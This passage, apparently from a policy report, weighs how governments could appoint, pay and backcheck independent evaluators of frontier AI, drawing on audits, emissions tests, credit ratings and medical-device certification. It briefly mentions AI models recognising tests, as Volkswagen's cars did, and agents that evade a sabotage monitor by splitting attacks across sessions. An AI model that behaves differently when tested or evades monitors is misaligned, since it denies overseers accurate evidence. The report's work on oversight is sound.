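Where plants chose their own auditors, the auditors reported only 7% of particle readings above the limit, while backchecks found 59% above it. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the backchecks found, which shows that some false reporting continued.

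Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the plants with assigned auditors than at the others. The new rules therefore changed how existing auditors behaved and didn't merely attract more honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the overall drop, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It closed plants, cut off their power or threatened to close them in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

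These results have some weaknesses. About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit report. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also inflate the average effect on pollution. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks that effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The study lasted only two years, and backcheckers might eventually have started colluding with auditors. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but in the funder's report they say they can't rule out that society was no better off.

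### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, backchecks and bonuses, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. The researchers had too few plants (473) to test each part alone. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee but no backchecks could keep the extra money without doing better audits, and one that faced backchecks but needed the plant to rehire it would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

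Two comparisons suggest that the bonuses and the backchecks each made reporting more accurate. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar rise at the other plants. Auditors whose work had recently been backchecked also became more accurate at plants where they had not expected a backcheck. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the effect.

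A second experiment shows that checking alone may not be enough. The researchers arranged for retired officials to make extra inspections at about half of a larger sample of 961 plants, raising their average from 1.4 to 3.1 inspections a year. In a preliminary analysis, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator cited the plants with extra inspections more than twice as often as the others but didn't impose significantly more costly penalties. Pollution at these plants fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance.

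Random assignment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to apply to AI, because it doesn't require a perfect measure of the truth. Backchecks and accuracy bonuses are harder to copy. The auditors and colleges in Gujarat measured the same chemicals with the same procedures, so a large gap between their readings was suspicious. Honest AI evaluators can disagree, so a bonus for matching the second evaluator would encourage both to use the standard test, even if it misses the danger. Backchecks would work better on specific claims, such as the detection rate of the invented developer's sabotage monitor, than on the probability of a catastrophe.

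If only six developers each had one audit a year, a 20% backcheck rate would produce about one backcheck a year, too few to tell a lenient evaluator from an unlucky one. More honest reports might also change less than they did in Gujarat, where plants cut their pollution when an honest report could lead to a penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a developer could ignore most of an IVO's recommendations.

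India adopted part of the approach nationally in rules the government issued on August 29, 2025, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. Vajiram & Ravi's *Centre Approves Independent Environment Auditors under Environment Audit Rules 2025* says the rules assign auditors at random, but a *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* on the rules says they leave the assignment method and the fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the scheme will also need pooled fees and repeat audits, both of which Gujarat's experiment had.

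### Competition among New York's garages

In New York State, licensed private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less. They make much more from servicing and repairs, which cost an estimated $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. A garage that fails a car may lose that business, because owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

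*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. It compared pass rates at facilities with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the area, and the year. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, this means that roughly one in 80 failures became a pass. The effect shrank with each further rival, and rivals beyond the sixth had no detectable effect.

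The researchers inferred cheating from pass rates, but areas with many garages might also have better-maintained cars, or garages there might learn tricks from their neighbors. To test this, the researchers looked at facilities that inspect only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of the police or a power company, and so have no customers to lose. Having more garages nearby didn't raise these facilities' pass rates. Competition also had more effect on the cars whose tests were easiest to manipulate, and little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. Together, these results make leniency the most likely explanation.

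New garages became more lenient under competition than established ones did. Government checks didn't remove the problem. In 2010, New York conducted nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its testing facilities, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109.

Competition would probably make AI evaluators more lenient too, but the size of the effect may differ. A developer can choose among evaluators as a driver chooses among garages, and in New York the first few rival garages had the most effect. Newly licensed IVOs with no clients would have the same reason to be lenient as new garages. However, outside experts are more likely to spot flaws in a report on a frontier model than in a single car's test.

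New York's experience also suggests that setting evaluators' fees without changing who chooses them may not prevent leniency. The garages charged a fixed price and competed on leniency. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment were also paid a fixed price, but they didn't have to compete for the plants' business. Bennett and colleagues didn't compare fixed prices with unregulated ones, so their study can't show that the fixed price made the garages more lenient.

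A regulator that tightens its standards should watch for results that improve too quickly. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. An AI regulator might be suspicious if a model's score moved just inside a new threshold without any clear change to the model. But it would have only a few models to review each year, so it couldn't use the statistical patterns that revealed manipulation in millions of car tests.

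Manufacturers can cheat even when the tester is honest. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with devices that could detect likely tests and change how the cars ran, as Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring the cars on the road, according to AEI's *The Volkswagen Emissions Scandal and the Urge for Collective Punishment*. The International Council on Clean Transportation, an outside group, had commissioned the work. The parallel with AI is close because models can also recognize tests. But anyone can buy a car and drive it, while an outsider can't test an unreleased model unless the developer allows it or the law requires it.

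### Credit ratings before and after 2008

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how rating agencies' business interests affect their ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency that judged complex investments backed by pools of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that issued them, which was more business-oriented, and the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

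The evidence on competition between credit rating agencies is mixed. Bennett and colleagues report that Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that ratings rose and became less informative after a third agency entered the market. But Xia's *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings became more informative after an investor-paid agency began covering the same companies. A new competitor may therefore help if the companies it rates don't choose or pay it. For AI, this is a reason to want at least one evaluator that doesn't depend on developers.

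Studies of the 2008 financial crisis disagree about how much of the problem came from sellers shopping for the best rating. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) found that complex securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which is consistent with sellers having hidden a worse rating from another agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found the opposite pattern among top-rated investments backed by pools of debt. Those with top ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those with only one. The paper suggests that the agencies had relaxed their standards to match each other. If AI evaluators did the same, publishing every evaluation would reveal bad results that a developer had hidden, but not that standards had become too low everywhere.

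In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, though sellers could still choose among them. In May 2010, the Senate voted for a stronger proposal from Senator Al Franken. A board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have assigned an agency to give each complex security its first rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this with a study and left the SEC to decide whether to set up such a system. The SEC published the study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but it didn't adopt the system, so the US has no results to show whether assigning raters works.

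Dodd-Frank also increased the agencies' legal liability. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings*, found that the agencies then issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades were less informative to investors. AI evaluators who feared lawsuits might also exaggerate dangers. This is an argument for limiting their liability, though not for the near-total immunity in the FRONTIER Act.

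Researchers could reach these conclusions because thousands of bonds have ratings and many default. Nobody could score AI evaluators on catastrophes in the same way, since there may be none for years and even one would be unacceptable. A regulator would have to score them on smaller, more frequent outcomes, such as whether they had caught beforehand a weakness that turned up after release.

### Opinion shopping, rotation and consulting in accounting

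In accounting, opinion shopping means changing auditors to get a cleaner audit opinion. It is hard to prove because nobody can see what the other auditor would have written. In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, Lennox (2000) used data on British listed companies to estimate the opinion each would have received if it had made the opposite decision about changing auditors. Companies would have received bad opinions more often under the opposite decision, which suggests that their shopping worked. This result depends on his statistical model.

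This finding means that a company can shop for leniency by keeping its auditor as well as by replacing it. A rule that examines only dismissals would miss a company that keeps a lenient auditor. Dismissals still deserve attention. US public companies must report a change of auditor within four business days and disclose certain disagreements, and the outgoing auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule would be easy to apply to AI because it doesn't require many evaluators or an agreed measure of danger.

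Rotation is a more drastic remedy. The United States requires the lead partner on an audit to change every five years but lets the accounting firm stay. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory rotation of firms when Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress didn't adopt it, but the European Union did in 2014, generally limiting a firm to ten years with a listed company, or longer under certain conditions.

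There is good evidence that new auditors make more mistakes. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud in American companies' accounts was more likely during an auditor's first three years, and no more likely when auditors had stayed for a long time. In Italy, which has required rotation since the 1970s, Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed accounting firms in 2003, nearly all of the largest firms said they expected costs in the first year of an audit to rise by more than 20%. These firms opposed rotation, so they had a reason to estimate high.

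Gujarat's original system made plants change audit firms after three years, but the reports were still false because plants could replace one lenient auditor with another. Rotation may therefore not work at all if the company chooses the replacement, and it has drawbacks even when it does work.

Frequent rotation seems poorly suited to frontier AI. Evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems, the systems change quickly, and there are few qualified replacements. Annual rotation would keep every evaluator in its weak early period. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning a client's business is expensive.

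Consulting for the companies they audit is another source of conflict of interest for auditors. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Sarbanes-Oxley then banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Research on the effects of these fees is mixed. In 2002, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies paying their auditors more for other services showed more signs of manipulated earnings. The same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail.

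This problem is harder to solve in AI because few organizations can do the review, and a strict ban on other work could exclude some of them, such as Apollo, which has already worked with OpenAI. But if an evaluator earns more from its other work for a developer than from the evaluation, it has much the same incentive as a New York garage that sells repairs.

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, but some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors that the board could inspect gave more warnings that clients might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors it could not inspect. The companies still chose and paid these auditors, so outside inspection seems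 to help even when auditors are not randomly assigned, though the countries that refused inspections may also have differed in other ways.

Inspectors of this kind rely on the auditor's working papers. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but warns that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An AI evaluator that must leave its notes with the developer would be especially hard to inspect.

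### The breast implants that passed inspection

European governments authorize private companies, called notified bodies, to certify medical devices. Each manufacturer chooses and pays its own. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. In 2010, French regulators discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

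TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records, which might have shown what silicone PIP was buying, and never ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that EU law then in force imposed no general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. These bodies had to act only if they had evidence that a device might break the rules.

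PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, so the case doesn't prove that the certifier was lenient to keep a client. A 2012 investigation by the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* is closer to evidence that manufacturers shop for lenient certifiers. Reporters posed as the makers of a hip implant with a dangerous design and found a certifier willing to approve it. This showed that a lenient certifier was available, but not how many real manufacturers had looked for one.

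The PIP case applies to AI better than most of the statistical evidence, because it involved a rare, severe failure that the manufacturer concealed. An AI evaluator that reads only the safety report, on dates the developer knows in advance, could miss a concealed hazard, as PIP's auditors missed the industrial silicone. Records that the developer made for other purposes, such as computing bills and raw test logs, would be harder to falsify consistently.

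The EU's response included surprise inspections at least once every five years and closer supervision of the notified bodies, but manufacturers still choose and pay them. Too few notified bodies qualified under the new rules to handle all the devices that needed new certificates, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028. A government that sets high standards for AI evaluators could face the same shortage sooner, because it would start with far fewer evaluators.

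## Appointing, paying and checking evaluators

Most outside reviews of frontier models still begin with an invitation or a contract from the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the company controls the terms in both cases. A government can change who chooses the evaluator, who pays it and who checks its work, but it has to get all three right. New York fixed the price of its emissions tests, but garages were still lenient, probably because drivers could choose their garage.

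The table compares six ways of appointing an evaluator, starting with the one that gives the developer the most choice. Insurance is hard to place in that order because the developer would choose the insurer, and the insurer would choose the evaluator.

| Who appoints | Picking a lenient evaluator | Publishing only the best result | Dropping a critic | Narrowing the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, which discloses its choice | Possible but visible | Harder if it must disclose every engagement | Possible but visible | Possible but visible |
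| The developer, from a licensed pool | Possible within the pool | Possible unless every report goes to the regulator | Possible | Harder if the license sets a minimum scope |
| The developer, subject to the regulator's veto | Harder | Possible | Harder if the veto covers dismissals | Harder if the veto covers the contract |
| The regulator | Blocked | Blocked for the assigned review | Blocked | Blocked if the regulator writes the scope |
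| A lottery | Blocked, for the regulator too | Blocked for the assigned review | Blocked | Needs a separate rule |
| An insurer | Costly for the insurer, up to a limit | Possible unless the insurer must publish | Possible by changing insurers | Possible through exclusions in the policy |

Changing who appoints the evaluator doesn't by itself determine what the evaluator examines. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, partly to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. For the hypothetical sabotage monitor, a standard term could require separate results for each kind of attack, so no contract could leave out attacks that an agent splits across sessions.

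### Free choice with disclosure

Developers prefer to decide when to bring in outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use such assessments "where appropriate". There is a reasonable case for this, since the developer knows which skills the job needs, can start quickly, and may share more with people it trusts.

Disclosure, for example on the audit cards that Staufer and colleagues designed, lets readers see which evaluator the developer chose. But a reader who learns that the developer chose the lenient Evaluator A still doesn't know that Evaluator B would have given the same monitor a failing grade.

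Readers also have to decide how to treat a company that discloses little. Buck writes in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that a grader who marks companies down for missing information gives them a reason to disclose it, but the grades are then no longer the grader's best estimates. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored developers on safety, initially gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little. Some Google DeepMind employees said this made the site less credible. A regulator can avoid this trade-off by making disclosure compulsory.

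### Choice from a licensed pool

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. They argued that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into detailed rules, and that self-regulation doesn't hold companies accountable to the public. Hadfield was then at the University of Toronto and OpenAI, and Clark was at Anthropic, so the proposal came partly from people at companies it would cover.

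Dean Ball, a policy analyst, calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom, which takes no money from AI developers, turned it into model legislation. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, Fathom praised it for licensing competing verifiers without fixing one testing method in law, and for letting the government revoke a verifier's license when its work fails in practice. But Fathom wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

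Licensing excludes incompetent evaluators and those with obvious conflicts of interest. It doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of the rest unless the license also sets minimum standards for the work. For example, evaluators A and B could both get licenses, but a rule that a monitor must catch most attempts of every kind would force them to reach the same verdict.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wrote the AI Frontiers essay against letting developers hire their own referees, argues that a government would need its own experts to police private verifiers, and that once it had those experts, it would have much less reason to use private verifiers at all. He is right that a regulator would need some experts, but checking a sample of a verifier's work takes far fewer people than doing all of it. A government might therefore be able to supervise private verifiers long before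 it could replace them.

The threat to revoke a license is also weaker when few evaluators hold one. Connecticut's pilot allows up to five IVOs. If five shared the work equally and the state removed one, each of the others would take on 25% more work. Officials might keep a mediocre evaluator to avoid that. In Connecticut, certification would also help a company defend itself in court, which makes an easy pass more valuable.

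### Choice subject to a veto

A regulator with too few staff to run appointments could let the developer nominate an evaluator and keep the right to reject the nominee. Anthropic already has a private version of this, in which its Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the company's choice of outside reviewers.

A regulator with a veto can block an evaluator that is unqualified or owns shares in the developer, but it would struggle to justify refusing one that is well qualified and slightly too lenient. The developer could also nominate someone shortly before a planned release, when a refusal would cause an expensive delay. To prevent this, the regulator could set an early deadline for nominations and appoint an evaluator itself if it refuses two nominees.

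The regulator would have more influence if it asked the developer for three names and picked one. The regulator should also have to approve any early end to the contract. This would take little work, because few contracts end early, and it would protect an evaluator when a critical draft might lead to its dismissal.

### Assignment by the regulator or by lot

If the regulator assigns the evaluator, the developer can't pick a lenient one or drop a strict one. The regulator can also match the evaluator's skills to the danger, sending a biological specialist to one company and a security firm to another. The European Commission can already choose the evaluator when it orders an evaluation.

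But governments also have reasons to be lenient. Officials may want a national company to beat foreign rivals, or may already be using the model. They might also send a hostile evaluator to a company they dislike. Publishing the reasons for choosing each evaluator would help, and selecting evaluators at random would remove officials' discretion. The best field evidence for random assignment comes from Gujarat, where it was one of four changes that together sharply reduced false reports.

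The random draw that assigns an evaluator has to be final unless the developer proves a conflict of interest. Suppose one of five eligible evaluators is lenient. A single draw gives the developer a 20% chance of getting that evaluator. If the developer can reject the first result without giving a reason and draw again from the other four, the chance rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. A second such rejection raises it to 60%.

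A simple random draw could also assign a cybersecurity firm to judge a claim about biological viruses. The regulator can avoid this by running a separate draw for each type of danger, though each draw would then include fewer evaluators.

Compulsory assignment may also make developers less forthcoming. Anthropic told METR about flaws in its experiments that weren't in either version of its report, and a company might not volunteer such information to an evaluator it didn't want. Assigned evaluators therefore need a legal right to documents, logs and private interviews.

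### An insurer with money at stake

Weil's alternative is to make developers carry liability insurance and let the insurers judge the danger. Insurers would have a reason to judge it accurately, because they would lose money on claims if they charged too little and lose clients if they charged too much. An insurer could hire the same specialists an IVO would, keep watching the developer while the policy runs, and require it to fix a weakness as a condition of coverage. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims.

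Weil draws on the history of Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical goods. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but Weil argues this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. A rogue AI model might attack a company that never bought it, so customers put less pressure on the developer.

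Insurers have covered new technologies, including satellites and nuclear reactors, with little history to go on. For AI, they could base the price on the model's training compute, its test results and how widely the developer releases it. Charging more when a developer reveals little would give it a financial reason to be open. Policies would normally last a year, and a major new training run would trigger a new assessment.

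Weil acknowledges that his proposal works only for losses the insurer can pay. Suppose an insurer can lose at most $5 billion. A 2% annual chance of a $500 million accident has an expected cost to the insurer of $10 million a year. A 0.1% annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost to society of $1 billion a year, which is 100 times as much, but the insurer's loss stops at that limit, so its expected cost is only $5 million a year.

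One remedy is for developers to share the cost of a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. If six developers each owed up to $10 billion after a catastrophe that any of them caused, the insurer and developers together would have $65 billion at stake. Their expected cost would be $65 million, which is still only 6.5% of the expected loss. Weil also suggests a government backstop and punitive damages for near misses. He would keep public oversight for the most extreme dangers, so the government would still need AI experts, though perhaps fewer.

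Developers could also look for lenient insurers. An insurer with little capital can be careless about large losses because it would go bankrupt before paying them, so solvency rules are important. An insurer could also exclude the most worrying risks from the policy, and Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have already asked governments about such exclusions. The law would need to forbid exclusions for the harms that compulsory insurance is meant to cover, and to make developers liable for those harms.

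Insurers would not normally publish their findings. Weil proposes requiring them to disclose their risk assessments and making them liable for false ones. Insurance would then usefully supplement independent review for ordinary accidents and medium-sized attacks, but it can't replace a review of whether a model could help kill millions of people.

### Paying the evaluator

The first payment rule is that an evaluator's fee can't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues support this rule but consider it insufficient, because the evaluator may still hope for more work from the developer. Free computing power and other benefits should also count as payment, since a developer can withdraw them as easily as a fee.

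A fixed fee stops a developer from paying more for a more lenient evaluator, but it also rewards evaluators for doing less work. Suppose the fee is $1 million, a careful review costs $900,000, and a careless one costs $600,000. The careless evaluator makes four times as much profit. The regulator therefore has to set a fee that covers proper work, specify the minimum amount of testing, and check some of the results.

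*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at about $10 million to $50 million. The proposal is modelled on Germany's TÜV organizations, which grew out of an association that business owners founded after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865. But TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's defective breast implants while PIP was paying it, so the case for the fund depends on having the fund, rather than the developer, choose and pay the assessors.

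The amounts look adequate. If six developers paid $10 million each, the fund could spend $5 million a year on each company and have $30 million left for backchecks and training. Capital spending is a poor basis for the levy, though, because a developer that rents its computers could owe very little. Basing the levy on total AI development spending, which the FRONTIER Act uses for its tiers, would make it harder to avoid.

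A company could also stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund by bringing its members together and providing the first money. This would start the fund sooner than a law could, but a government should make the levy compulsory once it can.

Auditors in other fields often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. That limit may be unworkable for frontier AI, because an evaluator whose income came equally from six developers would get 16.7% from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, though evaluators could also take on clients outside frontier AI. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that no single funder be essential to an evaluator and that AI companies hold no seats on its board. An evaluator paid mostly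 by a common fund would not meet the first recommendation, so the fund should commit money for several years at a time.

Brundage and colleagues also list payments by insurers, by regulators and by business customers in high-risk sectors. They don't yet recommend any of these options because there is so little evidence, but they want progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026. Under the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI had announced by early December, the two companies still chose their own evaluators.

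### Rotation, dismissals and later jobs

Charnock and colleagues recommend rotation because evaluators can become too familiar with a company or dependent on it. Koivula and Tlaie would also replace an assessor after a set period. But new auditors tend to make more mistakes, and rotation may do little if the developer picks the replacement.

A single fixed term of about three years would give an evaluator time to learn the company's systems. The evaluator would also have less reason to please the developer, because it couldn't win another term. During the final months, the lead evaluator could hand over to a successor chosen, or at least approved, by the regulator.

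A developer should also have to tell the regulator whenever an outside evaluation begins or ends. The notice would name the evaluator and state the scope, the payment and, if the evaluation ended early, the reason. A public register could include most of this information without revealing trade secrets. Readers could then see how many evaluations a developer had commissioned before publishing a pass.

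The duty should start when the evaluator first receives confidential information. Otherwise a developer could informally show the same evidence to several evaluators and sign a contract only with the one that seemed impressed. The duty should also cover work described as a "pilot" or "technical advice" if it tests or reviews a model's safety. Brundage and colleagues suggest a related public tracker showing each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions.

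Cooling-off periods should apply both to developers' staff who become evaluators and to evaluators who join a developer. Long periods would exclude many experts, so Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a recent employee do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would ask the rest of the team only to disclose any they own, because former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

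### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have started to write some of these rules themselves. Eight organizations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control of its own analysis, reporting of methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

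SecureBio's *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* explains how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters, states which versions it received, and reports when its access was insufficient. It takes money from companies for some assessments and refuses it for others, and discloses which. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers can see a report in advance and point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavorable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

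SecureBio also keeps a set of test questions that it shares with nobody, and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. A much lower score on the private questions could mean that the others had leaked into the model's training data. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, so they can't train a model to do better on particular questions.

A government could quickly adopt AEF-1 as a minimum condition for a license. By itself, the standard would do little to prevent evaluator shopping, because its rules bind the evaluator and a developer can hire one that hasn't adopted them. It also requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence on a developer but doesn't remove that dependence. Contracts can still restrict evaluators that follow the standard. SecureBio says it controls the write-up of its public reports, which is hard to reconcile with its place in Anthropic's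 lowest tier of access, where evaluators need approval to publish.

### Backchecks, claim by claim

Suppose a regulator backchecks an evaluator that wrongly accepts 10% of claims. The chance that n randomly chosen claims include no errors is 0.9^n. For 29 claims this is 4.7%, so the regulator has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. For the same chance, the regulator would need to check 59 claims if the evaluator wrongly accepted 5%, and 14 if it wrongly accepted 20%.

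A regulator that received six reports a year and checked only the main conclusion of each would need almost five years to make 29 checks. But each report may contain dozens of smaller claims, such as the number of planted attempts or the date of a repair. If a report has 40 claims and the evaluator wrongly accepted four of them, 21 random checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one. This is fewer than 29 because the regulator never checks the same claim twice.

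One mistake doesn't prove that an evaluator is lenient, since careful ones make mistakes too. The next table compares a careful evaluator that wrongly accepts 2% of claims with a lenient one that wrongly accepts 10%, over 29 checks.

| Errors needed before the regulator investigates | Chance of investigating the careful evaluator | Chance of investigating the lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 95% |
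| 2 | 11% | 80% |
| 3 | 2% | 57% |

Two errors would be a sensible trigger for a closer look, but a license shouldn't depend on the count alone. Mistakes on separate claims may have a single cause, such as one faulty test, so the regulator should sample claims from different parts of the report.

The regulator should draw the sample after the evaluator submits its report, and the checker should reach a verdict before seeing the evaluator's. The checker also needs the evaluator's notes and the developer's logs. Many checks would be quick. If 24 of the 29 checks took half a day each and the other five required new experiments lasting ten working days each, one person would need 62 working days to do them all.

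The claims that support the main conclusion should be checked every time, even if they aren't drawn in the random sample. In the invented monitor case, that means always repeating the split-session test. The regulator should leave these claims out of the error rate, because they weren't chosen at random. It should ask separately what the report omitted, since a backcheck covers only claims the report makes.

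Backchecks can deter leniency even when they are too few to measure it. If an evaluator deliberately softened three of 40 claims and the regulator checked ten at random, it would have a 59% chance of picking at least one of the three.

### Making evaluators pay for bad work

Better detection also makes it possible to hold evaluators liable without ruining them. The hypothetical evaluator that stood to gain $6 million from leniency had to risk losing $120 million to be deterred when its chance of being caught was 5%. If that chance is 59%, a potential loss of about $10 million is enough. A non-profit might be able to insure itself for $10 million but probably not for $120 million.

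The law could therefore cap an evaluator's liability for careless work but not for deliberate falsehoods. Evaluators should be liable for a false or negligent statement in a review even if no catastrophe has occurred. The FRONTIER Act would instead give licensed IVOs near-total immunity. Brundage and colleagues prefer to protect auditors only if they have followed established good practice.

Too much liability could lead evaluators to issue false warnings, as credit-rating agencies did after the Dodd-Frank Act increased their liability. An evaluator shouldn't be liable for a reasonable judgment that later turns out to be wrong.

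Another option, which Bova and co-authors modeled, is a refundable payment that the evaluator loses if it misses unsafe behavior. It works when the payment is larger than the extra cost of careful work, so if careful work costs $400,000 more than careless work, the refundable part of the fee has to exceed $400,000. In the model, adding a bounty for catching unsafe companies made the scheme less effective. The payment may also need a limit, because very large payments in the model led to strict auditing even where the danger was low, which slowed companies down for little benefit.

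### When only one evaluator is eligible

Many of these rules depend on having several evaluators to choose from. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Apollo has since assigned six people to OpenAI, equal to at least 30% of that earlier staff.

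Suppose three evaluators can test the invented developer's sabotage monitor. The rules bar people from reviewing their own work and from taking part within 12 months of leaving the developer. Evaluator D helped design the monitor, and Evaluator E's monitoring specialist left the developer five months ago, so only Evaluator F is eligible.

A lottery would always select F. The regulator can't rotate F out or credibly threaten its license, and F can charge what it likes. F might also be the weakest of the three evaluators. The strict rules have made the evaluator formally independent, but they have also removed most of the pressure on it to do good work.

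The regulator could relax the rule whose breach is easiest to contain. D should stay out, because it would be judging its own design. E could take part if someone else led the work and the former employee did only a narrow technical task, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. The regulator could then choose between the two candidates by lot. It should publish the exception with an end date and, if E is chosen, backcheck more of its claims.

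Splitting the job would also allow more people to work as evaluators. Buck separates generating facts, for example by attacking a monitor, from analyzing the evidence in a report, and doubts that the same organization needs to do both. F could run the attacks while specialists in aviation or nuclear safety judged whether the developer's conclusion followed from the results. These specialists would need some training in AI, but not the skill to break a frontier company's monitor, which few people have.

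Public money can enlarge the pool more directly. The European think tank interface recommends grants and competitions for new assessors, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms team up with specialists. Newcomers would still need time to gain experience, so the first years of any compulsory system will probably depend on exceptions.

### What to do first

A market is small, for this purpose, if fewer than about five evaluators remain eligible for a given danger after the conflict rules have applied. The number is a judgment, but with fewer than five, one refusal or revoked license can take away much of the choice. A regulator in that position could proceed in this order:

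1. Require developers to register every outside evaluation that begins or ends. The case for this rests on the arithmetic of picking the best of several results and on economic models of ratings shopping. It also needs very few evaluators.
2. Impose standard terms that include AEF-1, a minimum scope, and a ban on pay tied to results. The evidence is mostly from individual cases, such as the narrow inspections at PIP.
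3. Backcheck claims using people the developer didn't choose. The sampling calculation supports this, as do the field results from Gujarat and from inspections of accounting firms, though neither isolates the effect perfectly.
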